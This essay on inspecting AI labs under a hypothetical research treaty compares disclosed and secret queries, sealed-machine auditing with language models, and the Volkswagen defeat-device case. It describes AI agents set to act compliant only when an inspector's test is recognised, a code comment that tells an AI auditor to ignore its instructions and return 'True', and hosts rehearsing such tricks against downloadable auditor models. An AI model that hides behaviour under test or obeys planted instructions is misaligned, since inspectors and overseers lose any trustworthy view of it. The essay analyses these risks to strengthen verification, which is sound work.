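# Disclosed and secret queries in inspections of AI labs, and how hosts game known checks

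## The problem: questions known in advance can be prepared for, and free questions can expose secrets

Inspections have been proposed as a way to check whether AI labs keep to agreed limits on automated AI research, in which AI systems write the code, run the experiments and help to design their own successors. No treaty imposes such limits yet. If one did, inspectors would visit a lab and run analysis software on its private records. The two sides would first have to agree on how much the lab may know about the questions in that software. A lab that knows every question can shape its records to pass, but inspectors who may ask anything can learn the lab's secrets while gathering evidence.

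The host is the party under inspection, usually an AI lab and the state that backs it. The inspector checks the host's compliance and may be a rival state, an international body or an independent auditor. A query is any defined question that the inspector puts to the host's records or systems, from a script that searches a million log lines to a request to read one file.

### Why such limits are under discussion

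In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for steering the pace of automated AI development. They argued that the companies are close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers did not agree on the remedy, and one of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful.

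Governments have gone less far. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither includes any means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). China's short record of their meeting gives little more detail. Verification matters because a state that restrains itself alone may fall behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that states may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can trust that others are doing the same.

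The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict certain categories of research, and it leaves an international "Research Controls division" to work out how to verify the restrictions. Scher (2026) starts from that draft in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and catalogues 28 possible verification methods. For labs that have declared themselves to the inspectors, Scher favours automated methods, in which software would read code, experiment logs and research documents and output only findings that bear on compliance, such as that a piece of code implements a novel training algorithm.

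Such software would have many records to read. Labs constantly log their experiments and the jobs staff submit to the computing clusters, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). Labs also have code repositories, internal messages and telemetry that shows what the chips are doing.

### What is asked, of which records, and when

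A query has three parts that the inspector can disclose or withhold: the question, the records or places it covers, and the time it runs. For example, an inspector with a script that searches job logs for training runs an AI agent started without human approval could give the lab the script but withhold which clusters will be searched. Or the inspector could disclose both the script and the cluster but arrive unannounced. Each withheld part makes the lab prepare more widely. A lab that knows the script but not the cluster has to clean the logs of every cluster, and a lab that knows everything except the date has to keep one cluster's logs clean all year.

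A disclosed query is one whose exact content the host knows before the inspector examines its records, even if the place or date is still open. A secret query is one whose content the host learns only when the query runs, or never learns. A random draw selects queries or records by chance from a set that both sides have agreed on, so the rules are public and only the outcome is unpredictable. A challenge query is one that the inspector may demand outside the routine programme, usually because of a specific suspicion. The host knows that the inspector has this right, but not when the inspector will use it or what it will target.

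*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes an open network whose members run AI models for one another and have their jobs audited at random. The network publishes the share of jobs that it will audit. A worker finishes a job and logs a receipt, and a public random number appears only after the deadline for logging. The network then uses a hash function to turn the receipt and the random number into an unpredictable fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below the published rate, the job goes to an auditor. At a rate of 5%, a worker knows that about one job in 20 will be audited, but can't tell which one until it is too late to do that job more honestly than the others.

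### Goodhart's law and four kinds of gaming

The economist Charles Goodhart gave the classic statement of why a known check loses its value. In his original wording, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Most people know the law in a later paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits to Strathern.

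High scores can mislead even when nobody cheats, because selecting for them also selects for the luck and error that raised them. Inspectors have to deal with the adversarial form of this problem, in which an agent with different goals knows how the regulator will use the measure and acts on that knowledge. In a small model by Manheim and Garrabrant, the regulator scores states of the world by M = G + X, where G is what the regulator cares about and X is everything else that raises the score. The agent sees this and then selects states by its own measure, N = H × X, where H is the agent's goal. For a lab that is breaking a treaty, G would be real compliance, X the tidiness of its paperwork and H its progress on forbidden research. If X varies around zero, H and N are uncorrelated across all possible states. But X tends to be high among the states that pass the regulator's test, so H and N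 rise together there, and the regulator's selection helps the agent.

This result occurs because the agent chooses what to do after seeing the measure. Disclosing queries lets the host do the same. Secrecy, random selection and measures that the evaluator picks only after the agent has acted all prevent this, and Manheim recommends each of them against gaming, with reservations about fairness.

Gaming an inspection means changing records or behaviour to pass a check while continuing the forbidden activity. The simplest way is to relabel records. For example, a lab could have its AI agents search for better training methods but log the work as a safety evaluation, and any query that filters by label would miss it. If a treaty permits safety research and restricts the rest, as AI Frontiers proposes, labs have a reason to fake the label. Scher raises a similar concern about software that classifies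 the work of AI chips, because a user or an AI model may disguise a forbidden workload as a permitted one.

A lab can also label work honestly but keep it just under a threshold. If agents may run for eight hours without human review, the lab can stop them after seven hours and fifty minutes, then restart them with their notes intact. When regulators capped the hours that flight crews may work, airlines treated the cap as a target and began to schedule crews as close to it as they could. Manheim suggests that, as a result, crews may now be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours.

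A host can also keep work out of its records by having researchers talk on personal phones and test their ideas on a small cluster that the lab never declared. They may not need much equipment. Scher cites a study by Barnett which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models, took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Keeping a query secret doesn't help, because a query can only search records that exist and that the inspector can reach. The inspector therefore lacks completeness, or assurance that the records shown are all the relevant ones.

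In the last kind, an AI system behaves differently when it recognises a test. For example, an inspector might instruct one of the lab's AI agents to launch a training run without human approval. The agent refuses because the lab has set it to refuse anything that comes from an inspector's account, but the next day it accepts the same instruction from a researcher. The lab might not have to arrange this. Scher notes that AI models are increasingly aware of being tested, and that evaluators lack techniques that still work when models are aware.

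### An example with 40 checks

A simple calculation shows how much unpredictability can add to an inspection. Suppose there are 40 possible checks, and both sides know the list. Each check would expose a violation unless the host has doctored its records against that check. The host has the resources to do this for 30 of them.

If the inspector announces five checks in advance, the host doctors the evidence to pass those five, and the inspector catches nothing. Announcing 30 checks would produce the same result.

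Now let the inspector draw five of the 40 at random and keep the result secret until the checks run. The host has to pick its 30 blind, and it escapes only if all five drawn checks fall among them. The first does so with probability 30/40, the next with probability 29/39, and so on down to 26/36. Multiplied together, these give the ratio between the number of ways to choose five checks from the doctored 30 and the number of ways to choose five from all 40:

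C(30,5) / C(40,5) = 142,506 / 658,008 ≈ 0.22

With five random checks, the host escapes detection about 22% of the time. The host still answers only five questions, so the inspector's gain does not come from seeing more records. With ten random checks, the chance of escape falls to about 3.5%.

The host's chance of escaping detection depends heavily on its budget. If the inspector draws five checks, a host that can doctor against 35 of the 40 escapes about half the time, and one that can doctor against all 40 always escapes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies sophisticated, well-resourced states as the main threat to such agreements, so inspectors could realistically face a host with a very large budget.

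The 78% also rests on three assumptions, any of which could fail in a real inspection. One is that the host must do separate work to defeat each check. If all 40 checks rely on the same job log, one convincing forgery of that log defeats them all. Manheim similarly points out that testing students in more subjects does not help if they cheat on tests. Software that uses a language model to read the evidence has this kind of weakness. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a design for an AI auditor that examines private code, considers a host that plants a comment in the code telling the auditor to ignore its instructions and return "True". If one model carries out every check, one such comment might defeat them all. The comment would remain in the signed transcript of the audit, but someone would have to look for it there.

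Another assumption is that the draw does not leak. A host that learns all five checks in time, or that can still rewrite its records after the draw, is in the same position as one that heard the checks announced. Even if the host learns only two of the five, it can cover those and 28 of the remaining 38, which raises its chance of escape from 22% to about 39%. Picking secret checks by judgement adds a risk that a random draw avoids, since, as Manheim warns, people gradually work out from past results what the evaluators look at.

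The checks must also be able to find violations when nobody has doctored anything. If each check finds a violation only half the time, the inspector's chance of success drops from 78% to just under 50%. If the forbidden work took place on an undeclared cluster that left no trace in the lab's records, all 40 checks may fail even without doctoring.

### Why a complying host may still refuse

By this calculation, an inspector would want a list of far more than 40 questions, or ideally the right to ask anything. But even a host that has broken no rules can have good reasons to refuse that right.

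The host's main fear is leakage, meaning anything the inspector learns beyond whether the host complied. The evidence of what ran on a lab's chips contains business secrets and customer data, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes, so the host cannot prove its compliance by handing everything over. Algorithmic secrets are especially exposed. In Scher's account, they are often small pieces of knowledge, so a few well-chosen questions might extract one. Restricting the answers to yes or no slows the leakage but doesn't stop it, because 20 such answers can distinguish between about a million possibilities.

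States also worry that inspectors may work for a rival. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering, none of which put a foreign inspector inside a facility. AI Frontiers, which would let inspectors read almost anything inside a lab, argues that rival states can already steal much of this material through hackers and bribed insiders. That may be true, but inspection requires a government's consent, and the risk that some secrets will be stolen is a weak reason to hand over the rest.

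Secret questions also leave an honest host with little defence against error. It cannot tell whether a query was meant to check compliance with the treaty or to satisfy a competitor's curiosity, and it cannot point out that the software misread a log. Manheim observes that secrecy undermines trust and the perception of fairness, and that measures chosen after the fact can look like an unfair use of discretion and create new opportunities for corruption. A lab that complies with the treaty still has reason to refuse a secret query if it has a valuable training method to protect, so an inspector cannot treat a refusal as an admission of a violation.

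## Agreeing every query in advance: jointly signed plans on a sealed machine

A lab that would refuse a secret query may accept one that it has read. The inspector and the host could therefore agree on and sign every query in advance, then have a sealed machine run it on the host's records. A sealed machine is a computer that neither side can tamper with. It runs only software both sides have approved and releases only the outputs they have agreed on. The host then knows that nobody added a query, and the inspector knows that the host did not change the query or make up the answer.

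### How a sealed machine works

Engineers usually build sealed machines from trusted execution environments (TEEs), or secure enclaves. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a TEE as an isolated part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. Someone who controls the operating system, or who opens the case and reads the memory, sees only encrypted data.

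Besides hidden memory, an inspector needs evidence of which program is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* how the chip supplies it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the machine computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip then signs the list of hashes and sends it out, a step called remote attestation.

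Each side then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also sends a random number for the chip to include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. A hash is of little use unless both sides know which code produces it, so the software should be public and compile to an identical copy every time. Either side can then rebuild it and get the same hash. The two sides send in their data only after these checks.

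Attestation certifies which program is running, but that program may still be harmful. For example, it could copy the host's records to an outside address, or let an administrator log in and change the code after the measurement. The two sides have to read the code for such flaws and remove them.

They also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the manufacturer to break the guarantees. A Chinese inspector at an American lab may find this more likely than a commercial cloud customer would, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, whose chips appear in the pilots below, are all American companies. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers the technology probably good enough for commercial models but warns that it was not designed to withstand a great power.

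Ordinary mistakes are a risk too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in a large TEE system built by Meta, including eight that could have let attackers bypass its privacy guarantees. One lesson was never to trust data that the measurement leaves out. *Agentic Witnessing* adds that attackers can sometimes infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a secure environment that relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring, so that neither side needs to trust any digital part.

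McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, put the usual slowdown from using a sealed machine at 5–7%, though it rose to 33–38% in tests with tools that record a model's internal activity. Both work on enclaves at Tinfoil, which sells the service.

### Auditor-in-a-box

Software that searches for a fixed phrase can run on a sealed machine without much negotiation. But many treaty questions, such as whether an experiment counts as restricted research, require software that can understand what it reads. *Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg, 2026) presents a prototype that runs a language model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) for this purpose.

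The two sides first write a plan that lists the inputs, the steps of the computation and the outputs. Some steps are Python code, which both sides sign word for word. Others are instructions to a named open-weight language model, one whose parameters anyone can download. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a companion paper, specifies that any change to the scope needs new signatures from both sides.

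Rinberg's main example is a lab that monitors its customers' chats for misuse. Here the customer is the host, and the lab asks the questions. The sealed machine creates a pair of keys and publishes one. The lab uses the published key to encrypt each chat log before storing it. Only the approved software, running on that machine's chip, can recover the other key and decrypt the logs, so the lab cannot read them itself.

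In a treaty inspection, the lab would be the host, and its job logs would replace the chats. Encryption would hide the logs from the inspector, but the lab writes the logs and could edit them before encrypting. Preventing this requires a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes a record's content early on (covered in a later section).

When a query arrives, the machine checks it against the signed scope. In Rinberg's example, a language model compares the lab's question with the published monitoring policy and marks it valid or invalid, and invalid queries never run. The two sides can sign the exact wording of each query, or they can sign a range of permitted topics and let the asking party keep the wording private. In the second case, the plan tells the host only what the questions may be about, and the host relies on a language model to reject any outside that range.

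If the query is valid, the open-weight model reads the decrypted logs and answers it. An output filter then controls what leaves the machine. Because the filter can be ordinary code, the two sides can limit each run to a single bit, a yes or a no. Rinberg notes that this limit holds whatever happens inside, so even if someone tricked the model into copying out a training method, only one bit of it could leave. But the limit applies to each run, so an auditor who ran one query a week would receive 52 bits a year, about as much as six typed characters.

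A host can appeal if it thinks the model has wrongly flagged it. It can correct a small error in its data and have the machine run the query again, or it can propose a second query to explain the first result, such as one showing that an apparent public figure's name was an internal product name. Rinberg argues that a flagged party has such evidence exactly when the flag is wrong, so the two sides can use a more sensitive classifier. This is too optimistic for an inspection, because a guilty lab can invent an innocent explanation and an innocent lab may never have recorded the fact that would clear it. Letting a host edit its records after a flag is especially risky.

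Rinberg counters abuse with a public ledger that nobody can erase. The machine logs every rejected query and every appeal, so a host that keeps trying small changes until one passes leaves a record of its failed attempts. When an appeal succeeds, a language model inside the machine adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." This summary is also an output, and a few words can carry much more than one bit. A treaty would need to replace it with a reason from a fixed list.

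In the prototype's worked example, a user uploads a batch of her own chat messages, and a lab may ask only what percentage are about work and what percentage are personal. The machine checks the question against the signed rules, sorts the messages and applies a minimum group size of three. It releases the totals but no text or personal details.

This shows that the steps fit together, but the prototype is far from ready for an inspection. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and see each side's data, and plans and data may disappear if the machine restarts. Rinberg also says that no hostile counterparty has yet stress-tested its guarantees. Even a capable model may lack the background to answer some questions, such as how a lab's scheduling software assigns computing power.

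The machine also cannot detect work on a cluster whose logs never reach it. Rinberg proposes that an auditor with wide access to the lab visit regularly to confirm that the signed checks are still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions to add. The signed plan would then depend on an auditor whose questions the parties had not agreed in advance.

### What OpenMined's pilots kept private

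In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then the AI Safety Institute, on the best-known demonstration of joint approval. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test that used public stand-ins for both sides' secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, instead of confidential test data.

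Each side put its asset on its own server, along with a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions and submitted it with rules about its inputs, outputs and how it could run. Both organisations reviewed and signed all the code. The enclave then fetched the real model and data over encrypted channels, ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

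The institute never saw the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and Anthropic never saw the biology questions. But Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, as Beers and Toner (2025) note in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that with larger clusters, the timing of messages between chips might reveal more about a model.

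The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Agreement took nearly 27 minutes, even though this was one small evaluation between friendly organisations with nothing at stake. At that rate, agreeing 100 queries would take about 45 hours, and rival states would probably take much longer.

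Harack thinks this approach could be used at scale today. OpenMined, which built it, has been more cautious. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot missed the central milestone, because neither side used the enclave to protect anything confidential.

Google and its partners did this in 2026, testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, with unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge several gaps, including that the model relied on proprietary code the evaluators could not fully inspect and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An auditor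 who trusts Google may accept these gaps, as AVERI, the nonprofit that ran one of the tests, did, but an inspector from a rival state probably would not.

### The mutual privacy problem

In the 2024 pilot, the developer could not see the test data but could read the test code. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give a definition that shows why this matters. Let I_M be everything the model owner knows and I_E everything the evaluator knows. Each side has a private set, P_M or P_E, which it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a set of things it requires from the other: R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if either side requires something that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if both of these overlaps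 contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In an inspection, the job logs that show whether the lab broke the treaty would also show how its best training method works. The inspector would also want to hide its queries, which the host wants to read. A signed plan protects the logs by disclosing the queries to the host, so it protects the host's secrets but not the inspector's.

Many proposals for private audits make the same trade. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2023 OpenMined design that requires the model owner to view and approve all audit code. They also cite two schemes built on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim about data without revealing it. Both schemes assume that the owner can see the whole audit. *Attestable Audits* (2025) instead presents a prototype in which auditors share their code and data only with regulators and publish the certified results.

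Harack warns that a party that knows the tests in detail can "teach to the test". For example, Bucknall and colleagues describe a developer who knows that an evaluator will measure only how many true cases a classifier catches. The developer can raise that number by making the classifier flag more cases overall, including harmless ones. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars recognised a published emissions test (covered in the next section).

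An honest host has its own reasons not to see the queries. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, the party under test, compares a developer to a student who has glimpsed an exam paper, for whom even a perfect score proves little. Similarly, a lab that has obeyed a treaty would gain more trust by passing queries it could not have prepared for.

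If both sides must sign every query, the host can refuse any of them. Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's deployments up to 2025, the model owner could approve or deny every research question, and they suggest that legislation could compel owners to accept important ones. Without such a requirement, a host that cannot doctor its records against a particular query can decline to sign it and cite its trade secrets.

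### Rehearsing against an identical copy

If the host does sign, it knows the exact wording of the query and which model will read its logs, and it can download that model. It can then run the same query on its own computers as often as it likes and adjust its records until the answer shows nothing wrong. The ledger would not record any of this, because it covers only attempts inside the sealed machine. Rinberg calls this a major difficulty, though mainly for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the data it reads. A host could rehearse misleading descriptions of its experiments in the same way.

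Rinberg's first answer is to have the plan authorise several models and use trusted randomness to pick one when the query runs. A trick that works on one model often fails on another. Suppose the host's trick fools three of five models. The host has a 60% chance of passing a single run, but if the machine draws a model afresh for each of ten runs, the host has only a 0.6% chance of passing all ten.

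These odds assume that the host fails to fool the other two models, but it can download all five and rehearse against each, which costs a large AI lab little. The host also knows the question and is unsure only about which model will read the answer, whereas in the earlier example with 40 checks it did not know which questions it would face. Choosing the model at random restores some unpredictability against tricks that exploit one model's weaknesses, but almost none against a consistent lie such as relabelled records, because all five models would read the same false evidence.

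Rinberg's other answer is for each side to place a private filter, which the other side cannot inspect, in front of the model to detect prompt injection. To limit leaks, the filter may read the data but not change them, and may return only a very small output. The filter does restore unpredictability against injection, because the host cannot rehearse against a program it has never seen. Rinberg expects that a host would not risk an attempt, since the penalty for getting caught is high. Between companies, the penalty might be a lawsuit. A treaty would need its own penalty, and a state might not accept a secret program's alarm as proof.

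The private filter also gives the host reason to fear leaks again. A program that returns one bit can answer any yes-or-no question, so a dishonest inspector could build one that raises the alarm whenever the logs mention a certain training technique. The host could appeal and show that its logs contained no hidden instructions, but the inspector would already know that they mentioned the technique. The ledger would at least show repeated false alarms. If the inspector instead openly uses the filter to look for treaty violations, the filter becomes a secret query, and the two sides no longer agree every question in advance.

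Trask, Messing and colleagues describe another way to run code that the other side has not fully read. The author of the code redacts the sensitive parts, and the enclave certifies that they use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. A host could then approve an inspector's program without learning exactly what it looks for. The program's result still leaves the machine, so the host would also need a strict output limit. The Gemini pilots give only weak evidence that this works, because the partners could not run the check on all of the code.

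These methods are promising because the host needs assurance that a query stays within bounds, and the inspector may be able to give it without showing the query. One attempt, the scope check in auditor-in-a-box, would let the host sign the limits while the inspector keeps the wording secret. However, the host could still prepare for the permitted topics, and if the list of topics were narrow, it could largely guess the queries.

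### When the host's knowledge helps

Some evaluators may do better work if the host knows their methods. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of an audit by ARC, the evaluation group now known as METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's methods. Developers often know best how to test their own models. Rinberg's example of the scheduling software suggests that they also know best how to interpret their own records, which an outsider can easily misread.

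There is also a case for wider disclosure, since nobody can judge the quality of a test they cannot see. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling but suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators without publishing their tests. They would give evaluators more access and information to replace the developer's help. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they would stay independent.

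Their answer is stronger for a treaty inspection. Anthropic invited ARC and wanted to find problems in its model, whereas a lab that has broken a treaty would use the same knowledge to hide the violation, and the inspector can't tell in advance which kind of lab it is dealing with. But much of the useful help concerns the records rather than the queries. A lab could supply mock logs in the real format, as the two sides did with their assets in the 2024 pilot, and explain what each field means. The inspector could then write and test queries that the lab has never seen.

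## Volkswagen and the published emissions test

Volkswagen knew exactly what the emissions test for its cars involved, as a lab would know a query it had signed, and it built the cars to pass. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the company a notice of violation of the Clean Air Act. Three weeks later, Grundler and Brooks (2015) told Congress that Volkswagen had installed software in its four-cylinder diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2015 that detected when a car was being tested. The software turned the emissions controls on for the test and off, or well down, in normal driving. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, a group of common air pollutants, on the road.

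### A test that anyone could repeat

American and European regulators test a new model before its maker may sell it. The car runs in place on a set of rollers called a chassis dynamometer. A driver follows a driving cycle, a schedule that fixes the speed from start to finish. The main American cycle, the FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds, or about 31 minutes, and covers 17.77 km. The rules also fix the temperature of the laboratory and the condition of the car.

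Regulators publish all of this for good reasons. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that standard, public conditions let an independent party run the test transparently and fairly. Another laboratory can repeat the test and compare results, and no maker can complain that a rival got an easier route. But publication also lets a maker tune a car to behave differently during the test cycle, which engineers call "cycle beating".

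Regulators had seen a similar case at General Motors, which from 1991 to 1995 sold Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. The change cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide over the limit. Laboratories at the time tested cars with the air conditioning off, so they never measured the excess. The company had to pay $11 million and recall the cars.

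Volkswagen had a stronger motive. A diesel engine can cut nitrogen oxides by feeding exhaust gas back into the cylinders, but this produces more soot and wears out the filter that traps it. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general put the filter's life at 50,000 miles in normal use, well short of the 120,000 the standard required.

### How the software ruled out a test

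Contag and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the software and technical documents of the engine control unit, a computer that Bosch built for Volkswagen. When the engine starts, a software block labeled "customer-specific acoustic condition" in Bosch's documents checks whether the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil lie within set ranges. They usually do, on the road as well as in the laboratory, so the car runs in its clean mode until the software detects something that rules out a test.

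The most elaborate check compares how far the car has gone with how far it would have gone in a test. Let t be the time since the car first exceeded a set speed, and d(t) the distance driven. For each stored profile i, the software holds a lower curve L_i and an upper curve U_i, and the profile stays in play only while

L_i(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ U_i(t)

Once the distance leaves this band, the software rules that profile out for the rest of the trip. When it has ruled out every profile (up to seven in the versions that Contag and colleagues examined), it can switch the car to its dirty mode. For example, a car on the FTP-75 covers roughly 6 km in its first ten minutes, while a car driven straight onto a motorway at 100 km/h covers nearly 17 km, which no city test would produce.

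Volkswagen could lose its certificate if the software mistook a test for an ordinary trip, whereas the opposite mistake only made the car run clean for longer than the company wanted. Volkswagen could therefore set wide bands for what counted as a test. An AI lab could similarly program its agents to obey the rules whenever an inspector might be present, and false alarms would lose it only a little forbidden work.

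The mechanism also grew. Bosch's documents show no distance profiles before May 2007, five from that month and seven by January 2009. Over roughly the same years, the number of engine subsystems that referred to the acoustic condition rose from two to ten. Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for the distance check, and it flagged 406 of 926 software images as containing a potential defeat device, the legal term for such a mechanism.

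### Three cars on Californian roads

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had already found that diesel cars on the road exceeded the limits for nitrogen oxides by a factor of four to seven on average. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the road emissions of diesels sold in the United States. According to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the award was about $69,387, little more than a third of the team's full proposal.

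Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars, which they called A, B and C. They rented two from agencies and got the third from a private owner. They fitted each with a portable analyser that sampled the exhaust as the car moved, and laid out five routes: a motorway and a downtown route in Los Angeles, a mountain road nearby, and city driving in San Diego and San Francisco. Only Car B drove all five, and it also went from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 km. Two of the cars had high emissions, and WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both were Volkswagens.

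The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, also ran both Volkswagens through the FTP-75 in its own laboratory.

| Car | Laboratory test | Set routes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
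| C (another model) | not tested | at or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

Instrument error cannot explain gaps of this size. When the team tested Car B with the portable analyser and the laboratory's instruments side by side, the analyser read 0.015 g/km and the laboratory's instruments read 0.018 g/km. The road tests also began with warm engines, which should have lowered the results, because emissions are usually highest after a cold start.

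Volkswagen had prepared for a published driving cycle run on a dynamometer, but not for an analyser in the boot of a rented car. The EPA's own checks on cars already in use had missed the problem. The agency tested a few dozen cars a year in its laboratory, some of them chosen at random, but as Thompson and colleagues describe the rules, in-use tests also took place on a dynamometer, over the same published cycles. Choosing cars at random could not help when every affected car carried the same software and went through the same test. An inspector who drew job logs at random and ran one known script on each would have the same problem.

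The road results did not prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars, and Car C exceeded the limit on a steep road, possibly for innocent reasons. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, writes that "serendipity played a major role" and credits CARB with taking the matter further. Sixteen months passed between the university's report and the notice of violation.

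Volkswagen kept refining the software after CARB began to investigate. In December 2014, it added a check on the angle of the steering wheel to new software images for the Passat. A car being tested on rollers doesn't turn corners, so a turned steering wheel is good evidence that the car is on a real road.

### The American answer: tests the makers cannot see

A week after the notice, the EPA wrote to tell every carmaker to expect tests beyond the standard cycles (EPA, 2015). It relied on an existing regulation that lets it test any vehicle under conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use" to investigate a possible defeat device. The agency warned that the tests might take extra time and add miles to the cars, and it reminded carmakers that they must supply production vehicles on request.

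The letter doesn't describe the tests, and the omission was deliberate. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's transportation and air quality office, said in Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*. "They don't need to know."

The phrase about normal use matters because it widens the range of possible tests. A carmaker that cheats has to keep its emissions controls on whenever a test might be under way, so it profits only from the rest of the driving. With a published cycle, the possible tests cover a few narrow bands of time and distance, and nearly all real driving falls outside them. If a test can resemble any normal trip, software cautious enough to pass would have to keep the controls on nearly all the time. The regulator doesn't need to run many tests to get this benefit, as long as carmakers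 believe it might run any of them.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the secret tests work, because secrecy hides their failures along with their content. *EPA Suspected Fiat Chrysler Was Using ‘Defeat Device’ in 2015* (Shepardson, 2017) reports that in November 2015, two months after the letter, the EPA told Fiat Chrysler that it suspected defeat devices in some of the company's cars. The timing is consistent with an undisclosed test under the new programme having raised the suspicion, but doesn't establish that one did. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars* (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder) describes the West Virginia team's later laboratory and road tests of five Fiat Chrysler diesels.

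### The European answer: public rules on an open road

The European Commission had a working group on the problem before the scandal broke. Thompson and colleagues report that the group saw promise in generating a new driving cycle at random for each laboratory test and in testing cars on the road with portable analysers. Even with a random cycle, the car would have stood on rollers, where its software could have detected the test by checking the steering wheel.

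The EU chose on-road testing. Members of the working group had supplied much of the data for ICCT (2014), which covered 15 diesel cars, 97 trips and some 6,400 km of driving. Since 2017, new models have had to pass an on-road test as well as the laboratory one. The public rules set ranges for trip length, the mix of urban, rural and motorway driving, temperature and altitude, but they leave the exact route open, and nobody controls the traffic. They also allow a car to emit more than the laboratory limit, at first roughly twice as much.

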